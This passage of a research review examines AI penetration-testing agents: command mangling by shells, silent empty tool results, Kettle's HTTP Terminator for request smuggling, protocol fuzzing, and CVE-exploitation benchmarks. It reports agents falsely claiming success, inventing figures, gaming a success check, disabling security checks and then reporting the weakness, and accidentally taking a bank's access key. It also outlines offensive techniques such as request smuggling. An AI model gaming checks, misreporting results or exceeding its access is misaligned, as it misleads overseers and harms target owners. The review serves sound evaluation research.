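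Claude Code's Bash tool changed 902 of its 7,491 exposed calls, or 12.0 per cent. The rate was 67.0 per cent for calls with a pair of backslashes and 100 per cent for calls of at least 8,000 characters. Across both shells, 1,199 of 11,982 exposed calls changed, or 10.0 per cent. These were about 2.5 per cent of all calls, which is the better measure of the risk to any one command. Because agents issue so many commands, about a third of the sessions with an exposed call had at least one that changed.

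These rates are lower bounds because the replay used the shortest wrapper the harness generates, and longer wrappers damaged some commands that the short one delivered intact.

The wrapper merged pairs of backslashes in 663 calls that ran without repair. In 535 of these (80.7 per cent), the wrong action ran with no error. Some of these changes may have done little harm, since a search pattern with a missing backslash can still match the right lines. The rate of failed tasks could therefore be much lower than 80.7 per cent.

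### Why the logs point to the model

Other changes caused visible errors, but the messages were misleading. In the same corpus, 426 calls failed with a Bash or Python parse error, which normally means the command was written with bad syntax. Yang and colleagues traced 306 of them to the execution path, 84 to the model and 36 to another interpreter that the command had started. In 253 of the 306, the wrapper had cut off part of a valid command. The agent recovered from 162 of the 306 by retrying, and each eventual success used 3.9 times as many tokens as one clean request.

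The researchers tested whether a reader of the logs could identify the cause of a failure, using 102 failures on which two human annotators agreed. The path had caused 56 of them. A language model that read each log in one pass attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the agent's model and correctly identified none of the path failures. Judges that worked through the logs in stages found about half of the path failures, but also attributed 20 of the other 46 failures to the path. The witness method identified 54 of the 56 path failures and made one false attribution.

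The 95.1 per cent comes from one judge, based on Qwen2.5-72B, and a sample drawn separately from each category of cause, so it isn't an estimate for agent failures in general. A stronger judge might detect suspicious error messages more often, but it would still lack the key evidence because an ordinary log doesn't record what each hop received. Deng and colleagues' log-based labels have the same weakness.

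Yang and colleagues found the same kind of confusion in controlled tests. They asked 13 models to record a change in a version-control system with a message that contained quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but the intended message arrived in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported success.

The path a command takes to a tool can reverse which of two models performs better. On 135 tasks made up of linked tool calls, Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more than Hermes-3 when the calls went directly to the tools, but two or three fewer when they went through PowerShell. Repairing the PowerShell path put Qwen2.5-72B back ahead by four or five tasks.

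### Repairing the path

Adding more quotation marks or backslashes often just moves the damage to the next parser. Yang and colleagues' repair, INTACT, instead sends the command through a channel that the faulty hop does not parse. For example, it may save the command in a file and have the shell read the file. If no available channel can carry the command unchanged, INTACT does not run it and reports which hop is responsible.

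INTACT was tested on pairs of tasks that differed in one piece of text. The version with harmless text passed, and the version with difficult punctuation failed. The test kept the model's actions fixed and changed only the faulty hops in the path that commands take before they run. The path had altered a call in 173 pairs, and the repair recovered 137 of them (79.2 per cent). It recovered none of the 187 pairs without an altered call, which is good evidence that the gain came from repairing the path. In 22 of the 36 pairs with an altered call that were not recovered, the run failed at an action that no hop had changed. In another 12, the agent had already given up after a misleading error.

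A fault at one hop can hide the benefit of fixing another. On a PowerShell path that altered commands twice, repairing the wrapper alone recovered 31 of 69 pairs, repairing the process interface alone recovered none, and repairing both recovered all 69. A developer who fixes one hop and sees little improvement could wrongly conclude that the path was not the problem.

### Linux and remote tool machines

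The Windows rates do not apply directly to security agents, which mostly run their tools on Linux. On Linux, Yang and colleagues found no changes to the command when the harness passed all of it to Bash as one argument. This held for 1,779 calls from four harnesses, 4,012 calls by nine developers, and 161,214 Codex calls from developers outside the main study.

Changes did occur when the harness processed the command before Bash read it, or used a different shell. The researchers tested these methods on five collections of commands, with no model involved:

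| How the command reaches the shell | Commands changed silently | Commands changed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| As one argument to Bash | 0 | 0 |
| Typed into an interactive Bash session (Terminus-2) | 4 | 3 |
| Split up and rejoined with semicolons (SWE-ReX) | 12 | 1 |
| With special characters escaped (OpenHands) | 29 | 5 |
| Through dash, a simpler shell, instead of Bash | 45 | 27 |

Typing commands into an interactive session causes trouble because Bash then turns on features meant for people. A tab makes it try to complete a word, and some exclamation marks make it try to repeat an earlier command. The resulting error message appeared in 1,532 of 113,674 public agent runs with harnesses that type commands this way, and in none of the 90,036 runs with other harnesses.

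A security agent may face another risk if its harness sends commands to a separate machine or container, because some wrappers put the whole command between double quotes for a second shell to read. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 56 small Linux tasks. Each model wrote one command per task, and the researchers ran it both directly and through an extra double-quoted shell. The extra shell reduced success by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across eight model configurations. A real remote-login connection produced nearly the same losses.

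These effects are large, but the researchers chose tasks with difficult punctuation and deliberately left out the protection a careful wrapper would add. The results therefore measure how harmful an unprotected wrapper is, not how common such wrappers are. Adding the correct protection or saving the command as a temporary script restored every command that had worked when run directly.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether a model can work around the path. Yang and colleagues conclude that it can't, partly because one model solved fewer task pairs (36 instead of 50) after they described the path to it. In QuoteBench, telling models about the wrapper in one sentence recovered 30.4 to 60.7 percentage points for six of the eight configurations, and GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 30.4 to 91.1 per cent. The difference may come from QuoteBench's stronger models and simpler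 wrapper. The adaptation was still fragile, as GPT-5.6-sol's adapted commands succeeded only 55.4 per cent of the time when the researchers ran them without the wrapper.

Neither study tested a security agent, but it is reasonable to infer that a harness that passes commands to Bash intact should avoid most of these changes, while one that types commands into a terminal or adds an unprotected remote shell may alter them. A success code does not reliably show that a run succeeded, because 23.4 to 47.0 per cent of the failed runs in QuoteBench returned one.

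### Wrong answers with a success code

A service can also receive a command intact but answer a different question. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in commercial web services that agents use as tools. They sent four versions of a query to a service for finding people by job and company size. The service expected the abbreviation `vp` and a comma between the two ends of a size range.

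| Seniority filter | Company-size filter | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | none | 160,884 |

All four requests returned the standard web code for success. The unfamiliar job title produced an empty list, as if no such people existed. The hyphen made the service ignore the size filter, so it returned the same number of results as a query without it. The unfiltered list is arguably more dangerous than the empty one, because thousands of plausible records give the agent little reason to check.

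The researchers then sent 219 slightly wrong values to services from 27 vendors. When the schema stated the permitted values or format in machine-checkable form, none of 111 wrong values passed without an error, compared with 44 of 61 when only the written description stated them. A gateway between the agent and the service, rather than the service itself, rejected 110 of the 111. The researchers are affiliated with the company that runs the gateway, but they also found missing constraints in a separate public collection of 2,501 interface descriptions.

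Agents recovered poorly from these failures. Of 192 complete sessions with twelve models, 94 ended with an empty result. The agent recognised the problem in 12 per cent of those 94 sessions and repaired it in none. In 41 per cent it told the user that nothing matched, and in 12 per cent it invented a figure. Retrying didn't help, because the models kept guessing synonyms and never found the term the service accepted.

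Listing the permitted terms in the schema reduced failures on one filter from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The benefit depends on how easily models can guess the terms. In 355 calls to two other vendors, none silently returned empty results, partly because the models already knew the standard language codes that one vendor used. Listing the terms also doesn't fix other faults in a service, such as outdated data.

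In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded an agent's run with working tools, then replayed it with one tool response changed to inject a fault. They tested five agent configurations on 12 types of fault, with 10 scenarios for each type.

The agents handled visible faults much better than silent ones. Across the five configurations, they passed 43 of 50 tests in which a tool timed out, but only 21 of 50 in which it returned an empty result without an error. To pass the empty-result tests, an agent had to treat the result as missing data rather than conclude that the answer was "none". Agents still sometimes fabricated results after visible faults. After one timeout, an agent based on Llama 3.3 reported that a schedule was valid although the tool had never returned a verdict.

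Automatic retries raised the Llama agent's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. On silent empty results, they raised it only from 1 to 2, since a tool that gives a wrong answer once will often give it again. Small differences in these scores mean little, because the same agent, without any repair, passed 8 of 10 tests with a tool error in one experiment and 5 of 10 in another. Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios with silent data faults themselves, so the results don't measure how often such faults occur in practice.

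### Why "nothing found" is ambiguous

Penetration testers regularly have to interpret empty results. If a scan of a web application finds no weaknesses, the application may be secure, or the scanner may have searched the wrong pages, stopped early or been logged out.

Noumi and colleagues met several of these problems while building a security agent. ZAP, a widely used web scanner, relies on a person to help it log in. If one login setting is wrong, ZAP can keep scanning while logged out. Its traffic still looks normal, but the results omit every page behind the login. In other runs, a component finished without writing its output file, and the next stage skipped a whole class of vulnerabilities. The researchers report these cases from experience and do not say how often they occurred.

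False negatives are especially hard to catch in security work because nothing prompts the agent to look again when a scanner misses a real weakness. A false positive is easier to catch, since the tester usually discovers it by trying to exploit the reported weakness.

The harness can reduce the ambiguity by recording why a result is empty. Noumi and colleagues mark timed-out checks as incomplete and add a diagnostic note when a component produces no output. For filtered searches, the SilentProbe study recommends repeating the query without the filter. Testers could check scans in a similar way by including a port or page known to exist. If the scan misses it, the empty result is not evidence that the target is secure.

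## Why do malformed messages and unusual protocols cause agents trouble?

Security testers often have to send messages that break a protocol's rules, because many flaws appear only when two programs interpret the same irregular message differently. Ordinary networking software avoids sending such messages, so an agent that relies on it can propose a good test that never reaches the target. Unusual protocols cause trouble because the agent may not know what a valid message looks like.

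### How two programs can disagree about one message

A large website usually has a front-end server, which receives visitors' requests, and a back-end server, which produces the pages. The front end often sends many visitors' requests over one connection, one after another, so the two servers must agree on where each request ends. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, offers two ways to mark the end. A request can state its total length in advance, or it can arrive in pieces that each state their own length.

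*HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025) describes a request that uses both methods of marking where its body ends but gives an invalid value for the second. The front end ignores the invalid value, relies on the stated length and forwards everything as one request. The back end reads the same text as two requests. An attacker can write the second request, which the front end never examined as a request. This second request can interfere with the next visitor's request or cause responses to be matched to the wrong requests, so that one visitor receives another's page. Researchers have known about this attack since 2005 and call it *request smuggling* or *desync*.

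Neither server has to crash, and each may look healthy when tested alone. James Kettle, director of research at the security company PortSwigger, has studied these attacks for years. In *HTTP/1.1 Must Die*, Kettle (2025) argues that small programming errors often have severe consequences in this older version of HTTP, and that websites should move to HTTP/2 or later.

A front end can also block access to a flaw in the server behind it. *Testing AI for Vulnerability Research*, by the security researcher xclow3n, describes a back-end server that silently dropped part of a request after an irregular line. With default settings, every front end in the test rejected the request, so the flaw could not be reached. It became exploitable when one front end ran in its documented lenient mode. The effect of an irregular message therefore depends on every program it passes through.

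### When the client repairs the test

An agent's own HTTP client can also alter a malformed request before sending it. An ordinary HTTP library calculates a request's length itself and may tidy its spacing. If it stores headers (the labelled lines at the top of a request) in a table with one entry per name, it cannot send the same header twice. These features help most developers, but in a security test the server receives a corrected request and responds normally. The agent then concludes that the server handled the malformed request safely.

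A library that rejects a malformed message does less harm than one that silently corrects it, provided the harness passes the error on to the model. Silent correction resembles the way shells mangle commands on the agent's own machine, except that the library is working as its designers intended.

Testers need a client that sends exactly the text they specify. In *CornerCase*, Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a modified client to test QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, because each test changed something in an otherwise valid opening message.

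Gaps in a testing tool can also make software look sound. *LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (2025) presents Chatfume, which uses a language model to help with *fuzzing*, or sending a program many varied inputs to see which ones cause trouble. Chatfume found 12 potential bugs across several protocols but nothing new in software for DAAP, a protocol for sharing music. DAAP messages travel inside HTTP requests, and Chatfume modelled only the DAAP part without generating complete HTTP requests. The lack of new findings is therefore weak evidence that the software handles irregular HTTP correctly.

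### HTTP Terminator: ideas from a model, verdicts from code

*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an agent working with irregular messages. Kettle built a system called HTTP Terminator to find out whether AI could invent new attack techniques. He chose request smuggling because he had researched it for four years and could recognise an old idea presented as new.

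His first prompt simply asked for novel test messages and produced little that was new. Many of the messages looked like copies from his own published research. He didn't expect 10,000 runs of the same prompt to produce 10,000 different ideas, so he used internet standards as a source of variety. He split 138 standards for HTTP and email into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences and asked the model for one to five messages inspired by each fragment. After he removed duplicates, about 30,000 candidates remained.

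The candidate that exposed the most websites came from a sentence in the standard about a label used on responses. Kettle writes that he would have paid that sentence little attention, but the model tried putting the label on a request. The candidate's full design worked on no target, but a simpler version exposed more than 200 websites, including an American bank's. When the system later analysed its own findings, the model suggested as an explanation that some servers use the same code to read requests and responses. Kettle regards this as one of the study's most important discoveries.

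The evaluation code, not a language model, decides whether a candidate works. It first finds an ordinary request that always gets the same response. It then sends the candidate over one connection and the ordinary request over another. If the ordinary request gets a different response, the candidate has probably interfered with somebody else's traffic. The code does not specify what the changed response should look like, so it can detect kinds of interference that nobody has described.

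The evaluation ran continuously against 30,000 websites whose owners permit testing through bug bounty or disclosure programmes. It sent less than one request per second to each domain and found roughly 700 vulnerable targets.

### Mistaking normal behaviour for a flaw

Kettle then gave agents the harder job of showing that each flaw had real consequences for a site's users. He ran them in a popular coding harness and used MCP to connect them to Turbo Intruder, a tool for sending requests that he normally uses by hand. The agents quickly began reporting false successes.

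Their usual mistake involved *pipelining*, a normal feature of HTTP that lets a client send several requests over one connection without waiting for each response. The server answers them in order. An agent would send what the server correctly read as two requests, receive two responses and report a vulnerability, even though no other user had been affected. Agents that avoided this mistake often turned on connection reuse in the client, which produced much the same false result.

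He tried to correct the agents through their prompts, without success. He then removed the connection-reuse option, but the model treated the option as essential and gave up without it. He succeeded by leaving the option in the interface but making it do nothing. This deliberate silent failure removed the misleading evidence without giving the model a reason to stop. He also hid a response header indicating that the server was closing the connection, because agents that saw it tended to give up too.

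Human testers make the same mistake. In *Beware the false false-positive*, Kettle explains that people often believe they have found request smuggling when they have only seen pipelining or a reused connection, but that a real vulnerability is sometimes present too. APNIC's *Browser-powered desync attacks* (2022), which presents his earlier research, describes front ends that open a new back-end connection for every visitor. The tester then has to send both requests over one connection, where a vulnerable server and a harmless one can give identical responses.

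In that case, the tester needs a different experiment, because better reasoning about the same log would not help. HTTP Terminator avoids the ambiguity by using two connections, but it probably misses flaws whose effects stay within one connection.

Deng and colleagues' scheme would classify the agents' error as misread output, a capability gap, because the tool worked correctly and the model misunderstood what it returned. However, changing the tool fixed the error after instructions had failed to.

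### Taking the verdict away from the agent

At first the agents adapted a template script, including the part that checked whether an attack had worked. Kettle then split the script in two and stopped the agents from editing the part with this check. The agents still supplied the messages and a description of the response the victim should have received.

Some agents bypassed the check. For example, they described the victim's response in a way that also matched the attacker's own, so the code recorded a success when nobody had been affected. He added further checks to block these shortcuts and reports that the system eventually produced no false positives. He also ran each stage with a fresh context containing only evidence and scripts, so that bad reasoning in one stage could not spread to the next.

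Work by xclow3n supports the decision not to let the model judge its own findings. In one project, a model looked for gaps and contradictions in HTTP standards and generated tests from them. The researcher ran the tests against 23 servers, and 8 of the 55 initial findings proved exploitable through a complete chain of servers. The researcher had to build those chains because the model often reported combinations of servers that would have interpreted the requests the same way. In another project, models sometimes disabled security checks in the test setup and then reported the weakness this created.

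A system can produce no false positives and still miss many real flaws. Kettle does not report how many verdicts he checked or how many flaws the code overlooked. In one side experiment, an agent proposed sixteen ways to make an attack more reliable, and fifteen failed the automated evaluation. Kettle was surprised that so few passed, but he turned to another idea before investigating. The fifteen may have been bad ideas, or the harness may not have tested them properly.

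### Two bugs in the harness

The harness did fail in this way at least once. The first sign was a Meta server's strange response to a request that stated its length twice. Kettle investigated by hand and found that the server treated the length as zero even when both values were identical and correct. He told two collaborators, who scanned for the same behaviour and found an exploitable login server.

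HTTP Terminator had not found that server itself because a bug in his evaluation harness broke every request with two matching lengths. When he fixed the bug, many messages that the model had invented months earlier began to work. One of them affected most of a bank's public systems, and the agent accidentally obtained one of the bank's access keys while demonstrating the problem.

This is the study's most useful result for separating weak reasoning from weak tooling, because the harness changed while the model's ideas stayed the same. Before the repair, someone reading the logs would have seen a family of ideas that never worked and could easily have blamed the model. The bug had also been hiding the one new *pattern* of request smuggling that he credits the system with discovering. He does not say how many candidates the bug affected, so the study gives no rate for such failures.

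The second bug caused the harness to insert a stray character into the first line of a nearly ordinary request that the model had proposed. On an investment website, the altered request triggered a memory leak, meaning that the server's response included data left over in its memory. The leak happened to change the response code at random, so the evaluation recorded it as interference between requests.

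Kettle realised that his system was triggering other dangerous behaviour without flagging it. He added a detector for responses that mixed text with binary data, which revealed more memory leaks. A later, extended version exposed a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, which the project has since patched. Kettle examined each finding and oversaw each change, so the system did not make these discoveries autonomously.

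The second bug happened to trigger a leak, but the record still attributed to the model a message it had not written. Anyone who sent the model's original proposal again would probably have failed to reproduce the leak. Comparing the proposal with the text the machine sent, much as Yang and colleagues did for shell commands, could have exposed both bugs. A practice server known to mishandle repeated lengths would also have revealed the first bug, because tests that should have succeeded there would have failed.

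### The rediscovery test

Before building the full system, Kettle tested whether models could reinvent a technique he had devised but never published. The technique detects whether a front-end server rewrites part of a request before passing it on. Most servers reject headers above a certain length. If the front end makes a header longer, the header reaches the back end's limit sooner, so a tester can use that limit to measure the change.

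He first asked the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time, in general terms, how to detect such changes, and none of the answers contained the technique. The success rate rose to 5 per cent when he asked about one specific kind of change and ruled out an obvious but less useful method.

He then gave the models a hint by adding to the prompt the earlier technique that had led to his own idea. The technique compares response times for a domain name just within the permitted length and one just over it. With the hint, the success rate fell to 0 per cent. The models kept proposing ways to measure time and missed the more general idea of using a length limit. When he repeated the test with the hint shortly before publication, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 30 per cent of the time.

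The fall from 5 to 0 per cent is weak evidence by itself, because Kettle does not report the number of runs. If he ran each version 20 times, 5 per cent is a single success, and a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail all 20 runs about 36 per cent of the time. He would have needed 59 runs without a success to reject that rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level. His observation that the models consistently fixated on timing is more informative than the difference in scores.

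The later rise to 30 per cent is harder to explain by chance, since it would mean six successes in 20 runs, while the older models had none. He says the hint boosted the newer model but gives no score for that model without it, so the improvement could come from better use of the hint, a stronger model, or both.

### What one expert's case study can show

HTTP Terminator's model proposed messages that were new to a leading specialist, and the messages worked on real websites. This is a counterexample to NCC Group's *What the 13% Looks Like*, an essay about Kettle's earlier research, which argues that AI tools cannot find new techniques of this kind because no training examples exist until a person invents them. Outsiders can check some of the evidence, since the Apache flaw has a public identifier and a patch, and Kettle has released the system's source code.

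The case is much weaker evidence of how often agents succeed or fail. The researcher built the system, judged which findings were new, and chose which to describe. His employer sells security-testing software. The case includes no comparison with another researcher using the same tools, and his expertise shaped the prompts, the evaluation and the choice of what to investigate. A less experienced user might have accepted the pipelining reports as real.

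Request smuggling also suited automation because code can check for the signal it leaves, a changed response to an unrelated request. Many other flaws leave no such signal. For example, an agent that can see another customer's invoice needs to know whether the site's owner intended that. He advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to pick topics that are hard to evaluate automatically.

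He could not correct the agents through prompting, but other models or prompts might give a different result, and he does not list the prompts he tried. GPT-5.6-sol's better use of a hint suggests that some of these weaknesses may fade as models improve. A stronger model would not have avoided the harness bugs, because its messages would have passed through the same faulty code.

### PlayerTwo: a protocol the agent did not know

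The agent could draw on public standards and years of published research on HTTP. PlayerTwo, a practice machine from Hack The Box, instead requires the tester to work out an unfamiliar protocol. It was the only one of the 13 machines in the PentestGPT benchmark that PentestGPT v2 failed to compromise.

Deng and colleagues describe a custom game protocol that blocked an agent. The protocol had no public documentation and was based on Protobuf, a common format for structured messages. The agent identified the service and planned to fuzz it, but its planner abandoned this approach after three unsuccessful attempts. They consider that decision correct, and attribute the failure to a lack of creative reasoning rather than a lack of tools or reference material.

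Other descriptions of PlayerTwo make that explanation doubtful. According to Hack The Box's *PlayerTwo* (2019), a search of the machine's host names and directories reveals source code for the Protobuf service. In a walkthrough in *HTB*, zweilosec found that the service's error messages named Twirp, a framework with public documentation. The documentation explained how to address requests and led zweilosec to look for a file that defines the available functions. That file was on the target itself, and zweilosec found it by trying names from a standard wordlist.

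The agent needed a program that tries file names, and a long enough list of names to try. It didn't need a special client, because the service accepted ordinary web requests. The author's first wordlist, built from words on the website, produced no matches. The second contained 87,665 names, and the right one was more than 34,000 entries in.

Missing knowledge is a better explanation. Without the definition file, an agent would have had to guess the names of the service's functions, so fuzzing had little chance of success. But the knowledge was available from the public documentation and the target. The agent needed to notice the framework's name, look it up and search for the file before guessing, which takes careful reconnaissance more than invention. The planner's rule then made matters worse by treating three failed guesses as a sign that the path was too difficult, when the agent may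 only have needed more information.

This diagnosis is tentative because Deng and colleagues do not describe what the agent read or which names it tried. It may have seen the error message and searched for the file without success. The protocol was also only the first obstacle, and the tester still had to log in, modify a piece of firmware and gain higher privileges. Hack The Box rates the machine Insane, one level above the Hard rating in the study. Rerunning the test with the definition file supplied would show whether the protocol stopped the agent.

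### CornerCase: turning a standard into tests

A model may not use all of the documentation it has. *Automated Network Protocol Testing with LLM Agents* (2025) reports that models struggle to take in both the general purpose and the fine detail of a long standard in one pass. CornerCase divides the work to address this problem.

Singha and colleagues give the model one section of a standard at a time and ask it to copy out every sentence that restricts what a program may send. The model then writes tests that fall just inside and just outside each rule. If a name may have up to 63 characters, for example, the tests might use names of 63 and 64 characters. The system sends each test to several programs that implement the same protocol and records any disagreement. A model ranks the disagreements, and people examine the most promising ones.

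Some rules concern the order of messages. In SMTP, the protocol that carries email, a client must finish or cancel one message before it starts another. CornerCase generated a test that started a second message too early. Most mail servers rejected it, but one, Mailpit, accepted it. Each command in the test was valid by itself, so a tool that checked commands separately would have missed the error.

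Across 38 programs and five protocols, the study found 42 bugs. Developers have acknowledged 26 and fixed 18.

The researchers also compared the full method with a one-shot version, in which GPT-5 received the whole standard and wrote tests directly:

| Protocol | One-shot: tests that caused disagreement | Full method: tests that caused disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| SMTP (email) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 526 of 630 (83%) |
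| DNS (domain names) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 156 of 213 (73%) |
| BGP (internet routing) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 64 of 98 (65%) |
| HTTP (web addresses) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 297 of 757 (39%) |
| QUIC (opening messages) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 16 of 328 (5%) |

The full method found far more disagreements than the one-shot version, mainly because it ran 8 to 28 times as many tests. Across all five protocols, 52 per cent of its tests caused a disagreement, compared with 44 per cent for the one-shot version. On HTTP, the one-shot version had the higher rate.

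Having more tests is still an advantage if the tests differ from one another. A fairer comparison would repeat the one-shot prompt until it had produced as many distinct tests as the full method. Singha and colleagues did not try this. They also counted disagreements rather than bugs for each version. The full method's 1,059 disagreements led to only 42 reported bugs, partly because many tests exposed the same bug and partly because standards sometimes allow more than one response.

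Another comparison in the same paper gives clearer evidence for dividing the standard. The model found 28 rules when it processed the whole HTTP document at once and 239 when it worked section by section. For SMTP, it found 41 and 177. The model could recognise these rules but missed most of them in a long document.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Extremal Testing for Network Software using LLMs* (Singha, Qian and colleagues, 2025), made a similar comparison. Models were asked either to list the rules first and then write tests that broke them, or to do both in one step. The two-step prompt produced 6 bug-triggering tests out of 52, and the one-step prompt produced 2 out of 37. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck. A third prompt, which did not mention rules, produced none out of 36.

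The harness limited CornerCase as well. Its first HTTP tests used a fixed set of files on the server, so the model could vary only the address it requested. The tests improved when the researchers let the model specify which files should exist. CornerCase also has the model skip any rule that the harness cannot test. This avoids wasted work, but with a narrow harness it makes the standard appear to contain fewer rules than it does.

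CornerCase looks for explicit rules in one standard at a time and tests short exchanges. It can miss a rule that a standard only implies, such as the one behind Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in which a message claimed to be longer than it was. It also sends each message to each program separately. A disagreement between two web servers may therefore point to request smuggling but doesn't confirm it, because a real website may never connect those two servers, or its front end may reject the message first.

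## How much does an agent gain from being told about its target?

Agents do better when they receive information about their target, but the measured gain ranges from about 6 percentage points to 80. The range is wide partly because researchers have supplied very different information, which falls into three kinds:

- *Facts about the target* include which weakness is present and where it is. On the laboratory machine with the forgotten administration page, one such fact would be that the page runs a version with a known login flaw.
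- *General knowledge* covers how login flaws work and how testers usually look for them. It applies to many targets.
- A *near-solution* is a template for attacking this particular flaw, which may need little more than the target's address.

Giving an agent a weakness's catalogue number can amount to giving it the solution, because a model that has memorised a public attack may be able to recall the whole attack from the number. Human testers also look up published attacks, so supplying near-solutions is realistic for old weaknesses in common software. However, such tests provide little evidence of how an agent would handle a weakness that nobody has written about.

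### The 2024 comparison

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 real weaknesses that were public but that some system owners might not yet have patched. Fourteen came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that gives each weakness a number and a short description. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) when it had the description and only one (7 per cent) when it did not. The 87 per cent figure counts a weakness as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. Single attempts with the description succeeded 40 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

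Finding the weaknesses was only part of GPT-4's difficulty. Without the descriptions, it identified the right weakness in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If finding the weakness had been the only difficulty, it should have exploited about four.

A description can contain more than the identity, such as which part of the program is at fault. Searching also uses up actions. The agent took about 21 per run without the description and 24 with it, so any spent searching left fewer for the attack. Fang and colleagues also noticed that the agent usually settled on one type of attack and didn't go back to try others. With only five cases, it is hard to tell which of these factors mattered most.

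Newer agents depend much less on descriptions of their targets. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that by October 2025 agents had found, confirmed and patched weaknesses in real software without human help.

### Testing exploitation separately

Fang and colleagues' agent had to find a weakness before it could try to exploit it. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents try to exploit a weakness even when they had failed to find it. The researchers took 70 weaknesses in web software from two public collections, Vulhub and Vulfocus, and ran each target in its own container, which they rebuilt before every run. Injection flaws, such as SQL injection, were the largest group, with 27 targets.

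In the reconnaissance phase, the agent had to examine the target and name the CVE number of its weakness. If it failed, the evaluation software put the correct number into the prompt for the exploitation phase. Yu and colleagues call this *ground-truth injection*. They then calculated two rates:

- *Targeted vulnerability recall* is the number of targets whose weakness the agent identified by itself, divided by the number of all targets.
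- *Functional success rate* is the number of targets the agent exploited, divided by the number that entered the exploitation phase. An exploit counted only if it had the expected effect, such as opening a remote command line on the target.

Because of the injection, every target entered the exploitation phase, so both rates have the same denominator.

Yu and colleagues ran each agent with and without a knowledge base of templates for proofs of concept, which are inputs or short programs that demonstrate a weakness. They tested two open-source frameworks, each with two models, on all 70 targets.

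| Framework and model | Recall without knowledge base | Recall with it | Success without knowledge base | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 87.1% | 61.4% | 81.4% |
| Hexstrike-AI, GPT-5 | 47.1% | 80.0% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% | 84.3% | 55.7% | 77.1% |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 45.7% | 87.1% | 44.3% | 64.3% |

Yu and colleagues also ran five frameworks with Gemini 3 Pro on 50 of the targets. The knowledge base raised recall from 48–58 per cent to 84–90 per cent, and success rates rose from 48–66 per cent to 62–90 per cent. Hexstrike-AI's success rate rose most, by 24 percentage points. NeuroSploit's rose by only 8, although its recall rose by 32. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the rigid rules NeuroSploit uses to check its attacks, which limit how far it can adapt them.

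Yu and colleagues' results give little reason to think that finding the weaknesses in their tests was much harder than exploiting them, although the paper concludes that agents exploit weaknesses well but find them poorly. It cites success of up to 90 per cent and recall of around 50 per cent, but the first figure comes from runs with the knowledge base and the second from runs without it. On the 50 targets, Hexstrike-AI's success rate was 66 per cent and its recall 54 per cent without the knowledge base, and both were 90 per cent with it. On the full set without the knowledge base, CyberStrikeAI's recall was slightly higher than its success rate, whichever of the two models it used.

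### What an end-to-end score hides

An end-to-end test understates how well an agent can exploit weaknesses, even if finding and exploiting them are about equally hard. Without the knowledge base, Hexstrike-AI with Gemini 3 Pro identified 54.3 per cent of the weaknesses and exploited 61.4 per cent. If the two stages were independent, it would succeed at both on 0.543 × 0.614, or about 33 per cent, of the targets, which is about half its exploitation rate.

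The agent identified 38 weaknesses and exploited 43, so it may have succeeded at both stages on as few as 11 targets (16 per cent) or as many as 38 (54 per cent).

Yu and colleagues report one more number that helps. In the runs without the knowledge base, they counted 51 cases in which an agent failed to identify a weakness but exploited it after ground-truth injection. They don't say exactly which runs these were, but they give the number while discussing the five frameworks. If the 51 cases come from those 250 runs, the full breakdown is:

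| | Exploited | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the weakness | 91 | 43 | 134 |
| Agent needed the injection | 51 | 65 | 116 |
| **Total** | **142** | **108** | **250** |

On this reading, agents succeeded at both stages in 36 per cent of runs, compared with the 30 per cent expected if the stages were independent. They exploited 68 per cent of the weaknesses they had identified and 44 per cent of those they had to be told about, probably because some weaknesses are easier both to find and to exploit. An end-to-end score would still be well below the 57 per cent of targets that agents exploited overall, but the gap is smaller than multiplying the two rates suggests.

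A real end-to-end test could give a higher score than 36 per cent, because an agent can exploit a weakness without knowing its CVE number. Yu and colleagues report no such test.

### How close the templates come to the answers

The knowledge base may have contained the answers. Yu and colleagues say they prepared standard background information together with the 70 test environments. They don't describe keeping any tested weakness out of the knowledge base, so it probably held a template for most or all of the targets. They acknowledge that the results show how much the models depend on earlier exploit templates.

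If so, Hexstrike-AI's 20-point gain in exploitation partly measures the agent's ability to choose and adapt a ready-made attack. That skill is useful, but it differs from using general knowledge to build a new attack.

The same concern applies to recall, which rose by 23 to 41 points on the full set, compared with 20 to 23 points for exploitation. Yu and colleagues attribute the rise in recall to matching a target's software and version against the knowledge base. If the knowledge base covered mainly the tested weaknesses, it also served as a short list of possible answers. An agent without it had to find the right number among the hundreds of thousands in the CVE catalogue.

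Even with the correct CVE number and the knowledge base, the four configurations failed on 13 to 25 of the 70 targets. An agent with a template still had to adapt the attack, run it and respond to errors.

A better test would remove the template for the weakness under test and keep those for similar weaknesses. If Hexstrike-AI's success rate stayed near 81 per cent, general knowledge would explain most of the gain. If it fell back towards 61 per cent, access to the answer would be the better explanation. For future work, Yu and colleagues suggest having the software supply only the vulnerable page, the input field and the general class of weakness instead of the CVE number, so the agent would have to work out the attack itself.

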